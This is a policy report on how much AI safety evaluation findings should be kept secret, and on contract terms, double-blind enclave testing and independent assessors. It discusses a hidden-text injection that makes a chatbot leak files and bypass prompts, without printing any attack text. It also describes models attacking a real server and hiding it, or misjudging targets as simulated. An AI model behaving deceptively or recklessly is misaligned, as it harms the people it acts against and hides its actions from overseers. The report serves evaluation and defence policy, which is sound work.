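UK AISI is the most promising example. It kept publishing in 2026 after CAISI had reportedly stopped, and developers credited it with finding vulnerabilities. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also says the institute helps companies fix flaws before their systems are widely used, though here the government is praising its own institute. Open hiring may have helped the institute build a stronger team, but it is also much better funded than CAISI, and nobody has separated the two effects.

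Good domestic terms also didn't prevent the institute from losing access to new American models in the autumn of 2026. The EU's code could eventually provide better evidence, because developers have to tell the AI Office which outside evaluators they used and what access they gave them. If the office published this information with the length of any publication delays, researchers could check whether the 30-day limit works.

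## Which safety findings need secrecy, and what contract terms would let the rest out?

The EU code allows a longer delay if publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. One evaluation report can contain some findings that would and others that wouldn't. A report on the hidden-text flaw, for instance, might include the exact text of the attack, the share of trials in which it worked, an outline of the test, and a statement that the model failed. The US defence disclosure clause treats all four alike, although an agency could have a good reason to withhold only the attack text.

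### The case for restriction

Some true information is dangerous to spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an "information hazard" in 2011. A working attack on a chatbot is one example, because people can paste it in without understanding it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. That group may be small for a theoretical paper on why models fail, but for a finished attack it includes almost anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe also say researchers shouldn't justify publishing by assuming that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and advise them to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

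Publishing weapons information is riskier, because often nobody can publish a defence alongside it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. If a model gives correct steps for producing a pathogen, publishing the transcript gives readers those instructions. Techniques for getting such answers from a model can be dangerous too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

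Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, and leaks are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Questions can leak even if the evaluator never publishes them, because testing a closed model through its ordinary interface sends the questions to the developer.

Evaluators can also lose what developers lend them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March one of its researchers ran an AI-written app with a fault that silently switched off the login check, and somebody stole a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR believes the attackers obtained none. A similar mistake by someone testing an unreleased model could be much more serious. Sharing details of the training data also increases the security risk, though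 they help an evaluator infer what dangerous capabilities a model may have learned, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

The risk of theft is a good reason to limit who holds a model and how they store it, but not to limit what they later publish about how the model behaved.

### The case for release

Other researchers can check a published result, but safety research gets little checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of the main claim in each of ten papers, and found none. Navaie coded this small sample alone, and the confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check runs up to 28%, but even 28% would be low.

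Third parties also need detailed reports to check safety tests. Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests often don't let them judge how good the tests were, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds that fuller reports would let more experts suggest improvements.

Users can protect themselves if they know about a flaw. If a hospital learns that hidden text can make its chatbot leak files, it can disconnect the chatbot from email the same afternoon, without seeing the text. Developers also have more reason to fix a flaw if they know it will become public on a fixed date.

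Dale Corson's 1982 panel responded to calls for more secrecy in government-funded science by saying that "security by accomplishment" might do more for the country than security through secrecy, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a science policy think tank. The idea is that a country stays ahead by making discoveries faster than its rivals can copy them, which is easier if its scientists can read each other's work. This is a good argument about competition between states, but faster discovery does little to stop a criminal who copies an attack.

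### How far does the software analogy go?

AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about publication from computer security. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, it called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile.

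Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure usually works for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches most users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. But criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Flaws in physical locks are also hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

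"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. However, the paper dates from 2020, deals mostly with people who use AI to deceive others, and leaves out the benefits of openness unrelated to security. It also notes that if the technology itself is defective, a key remedy is to repair it.

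The hidden-text flaw is harder to defend against than a software bug but easier than a faked voice. The developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, as with software, but the update may not stop the attack, and anyone running a downloaded copy has to update it separately. Disconnecting the model does stop the attack, though it is a crude defence.

The warning and the attack should therefore be released on different schedules. Hospitals and banks should get the warning within days, because they can act on it and it reveals little to an attacker. The text of the working attack can wait until the developer has done what it can to address it. The vulnerability clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created could pass on such warnings. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), its purpose is to coordinate the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities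 with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

### Six kinds of finding

| Finding | Example | Case for secrecy | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack details | Exploit code or pathogen steps that the model produced | Strong, sometimes permanently | Vetted specialists only |
| Working bypass | A prompt that defeats the safeguards | Strong until there is a fix | Developer at once; public after a fix or a deadline |
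| Overall capability | The model solves 60% of expert hacking tasks | Weak once the model is on sale | Publish at release |
| Deceptive or reckless behaviour | The model attacks a real server and hides it | Weak | Publish a description; trim the transcripts |
| Test method | Number of trials, grading, questions | Weak for the outline, strong for the questions | Publish the outline |
| Yes-or-no result | The model failed the review | Very weak | Publish promptly |

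Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted similar material to decide what the British and American institutes should send to their foreign counterparts. She would share evaluation standards freely, decide case by case on detailed methods and on results for released models, and withhold results for unreleased models by default. Her main worry about sharing results for released models is that developers might resent the disclosure. That worry justifies negotiating publication terms with the developer beforehand, but it doesn't justify official secrecy.

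Capability scores generally don't need secrecy. Defenders use them to decide how quickly to prepare, and once a model is on sale, anyone can get a rough idea of its abilities by using it. A score also shows attackers which model is worth stealing or misusing, but it needs to be withheld only if it is so specific that it points to a particular target.

Official secrecy probably does the most harm when it covers reports of deceptive or reckless model behaviour. Every developer and customer would want to know that a model sometimes wrongly concludes its targets are simulated, and nobody could use that fact to break into a bank. Full transcripts need more care, because they can reveal the test's design to later models that train on them.

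Anthropic withheld one such incident entirely from a public risk report. A Claude model that Anthropic had asked to review the report wrote that the incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model's opinion of its maker's report is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

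Publishing a yes-or-no result would add almost nothing to the risk of exposing a secret threshold, because a developer in the government's voluntary review presumably learns its own verdict already. That risk is the one decent argument for hiding even a yes-or-no result, since a developer that could submit version after version and see each verdict might work out the threshold.

### Sorting a chemistry benchmark

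Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, published the DualChem benchmark in October 2026. It developed DualChem under a cooperative research agreement with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI), which chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models.

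Scale released the overall capability level. Models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. A chemist or an official can use these scores to estimate how much help a novice might get from the models, and publishing them doesn't help the novice.

It also released a finding about behaviour. Models usually answered a question even when they had recognised it as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The finding comes close to describing a bypass, since a malicious reader could conclude that ambiguous wording works. But that reader could learn the same thing in ten minutes with a chatbot, and developers can't fix their models' poor judgement without knowing about it.

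The outline of the method is also public. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them. The correct answers to the most dangerous questions would count as attack details and should stay private even after the benchmark is no longer useful. FedScoop's account describes no prompts for defeating safeguards and no pass-or-fail verdict. Scale's head of policy said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

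Scale's release therefore roughly matches the sorting. But outsiders can't check the 50% figure without the questions, and Scale has a commercial interest in showing that its tests find problems. A second team could rerun the test confidentially and publish only whether it got the same scores.

DualChem came out more than four months after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. Either the instruction didn't cover a partner's benchmark, or someone made an exception. If Scale had been working under the defence disclosure clause without a research determination, it would have needed permission to release any part of the benchmark, including the 50%.

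### Contract terms that would help

In 1982, Corson's panel proposed a deadline for review. Researchers doing sensitive but unclassified work would send a manuscript to the publisher and the contracting officer at the same time. The agency could ask for changes within 60 days but could not order them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants a similar default for the government's review of unreleased models, in which release would go ahead when time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power.

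Automatic approval after a deadline would prevent an officer from blocking a paper by never answering. But a busy officer might refuse everything on the last day, and a dangerous paper might be approved while the officer is away. The contract could exclude attack details from automatic approval and set a much shorter deadline, perhaps two working days, for a private warning to the developer.

Narrower grounds for refusal would deal with the officer who says no to be safe. Corson's panel would have allowed restrictions on university research only if the technology met four conditions:

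- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States was the only source, apart from allies with equally secure controls.

A flaw in a public chatbot would not meet the last condition, because anyone in the world can find it. But neither would a prompt that makes the chatbot explain how to build a bomb. The panel was worried about a rival state, not a lone attacker, so a modern contract needs another ground for refusal. It could let the officer withhold a specific passage that would materially help someone cause serious harm, if redaction or a delay wouldn't be enough.

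Navaie suggests a form on which the officer would have to state who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and when someone will review the decision. If any part is missing, the restriction fails. A public log records that a restriction exists and who signed it, and anyone can appeal to a fresh committee. The full procedure, with outside experts, would be slow and expensive for a single conference paper, but the five-part form could fit on a page.

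The panel also wanted the government to count its restrictions regularly. This would cost little and fill a gap that two university surveys still cover poorly.

The defence clause already allows a written research determination before the award, but the contractor has to get one. Agencies could make the determination compulsory for every evaluation contract. The Defense Department considered a similar system in 1984, according to The Harvard Crimson, with three levels of control over publication that each contract would specify in advance. For sensitive basic research, the department would receive papers 60 days before submission but could only advise on them.

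Researchers would then know the terms before they signed, and they would have a better chance of keeping the export-control exclusion. But red-teamers don't know what they'll find. An official who has to decide in advance may assume the worst, so requiring a decision could lead to more refusals unless the agency starts from a presumption of openness.

Separating open and restricted work would keep one controlled document from making a whole project restricted. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission already has open and proprietary tracks. A large university can manage the separation, but a team of six may not have enough people for two groups with separate computers. The most important finding may be that a flaw in the public model also affects the agency's copy, and that finding would still be restricted.

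Unclassified summaries take little effort to produce, and they can help even when the full report has to stay secret. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants favoured sharing broad conclusions widely and limiting detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. But whoever writes a summary can leave out embarrassing findings.

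An outside reader can reduce that problem. In 2025 METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance. An inspector general could do the same for an agency's summary.

Advance approval of named foreign evaluators, or of whole institutions as in the Commerce Department's June letter, would keep a team from losing a specialist while it waits for an officer's decision. Corson's panel would have gone further and barred only nationals of designated countries. A fixed approval list tends to favour well-known institutions, and someone has to keep it current.

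A project can lose the export-control exclusion if it limits foreign participants, so the list belongs only in the restricted part of a project. Approval under a contract also might not be enough for an unreleased model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it isn't clear whether the unpublished federal framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

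In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its owners don't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the cloud company running it can't read the contents. Trask and colleagues describe a test in roughly these steps:

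1. The evaluator or the developer rents the enclave and starts it with software that both can inspect.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of that software, and each side checks that the fingerprint matches what it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, along with any code they need.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out secret passages if a program confirms that those passages use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
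5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they have agreed should get them.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August the first double-blind tests of a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used questions that no model had seen, on subjects such as weapons and cyber attacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material.

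The guarantee was weaker in practice than in theory, because an evaluator would still have had to trust Google somewhat. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of the code. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The organisations that ran the tests also wrote the technical report, so an outside attempt to break the system would be good evidence.

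The computing overhead is under 5%, and Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The largest models would need many linked machines, which the pilot didn't use. The method also seems better suited to a fixed list of questions than to a red-teamer who reads each answer and adjusts the next attack, particularly if both sides have to approve new code each time.

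Singapore's testers examined an American company's model without holding a copy that could be stolen. If UK AISI could work the same way, American officials would have one less reason to make it wait. But the enclave doesn't change export law, which the Commerce Department applied in June even to remote use, or give anyone permission to publish.

### Research centres as outside assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed two changes to the review that Executive Order 14409 set up. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

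Under the first proposal, the Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are institutions that contractors run for the government over the long term, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared specialists, which would limit the extra cost. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

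Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get new models early. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations are approved, with no public rules for choosing them. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, but the proposal describes trusted partners mainly as critical-infrastructure firms, so an evaluation nonprofit might still not qualify. NIST could fix that by listing independent testing as an eligible function.

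The federation argues that the research centres would have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers for money. This gives them an advantage over evaluators who need a company's goodwill. But the centres depend on federal support, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains, and each has a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsor. That relationship is supposed to let a centre give independent, objective advice, but it also gives the centre a strong reason not to embarrass the sponsor.

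In this case the sponsor would be the Defense Department, which buys frontier models and includes the NSA. A centre might tell the NSA privately that its benchmark was badly designed, and the NSA might well listen, since engineers often disagree with their clients. The centre would find it harder to say publicly that a model already on military networks was unsafe. The centres would be independent of developers but not of the buyer, so they wouldn't count as independent evaluators in this report's sense, even with permission to publish.

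A different sponsor would help only partly. Another of the federation's proposals, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, calls for a research centre under the Commerce Department rather than the military. But the centre would also have to help keep American companies the world's trusted source of AI, and that goal would conflict with its safety evaluations whenever it might have to fail an American model.

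The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is more promising on this point. It proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose who tests their products. If the government supplied the money, the clearinghouse would also need protection from the agencies that buy AI. A defence research centre could still do the classified work, while an accredited evaluator with no defence sponsor tested the commercial model and published its findings.
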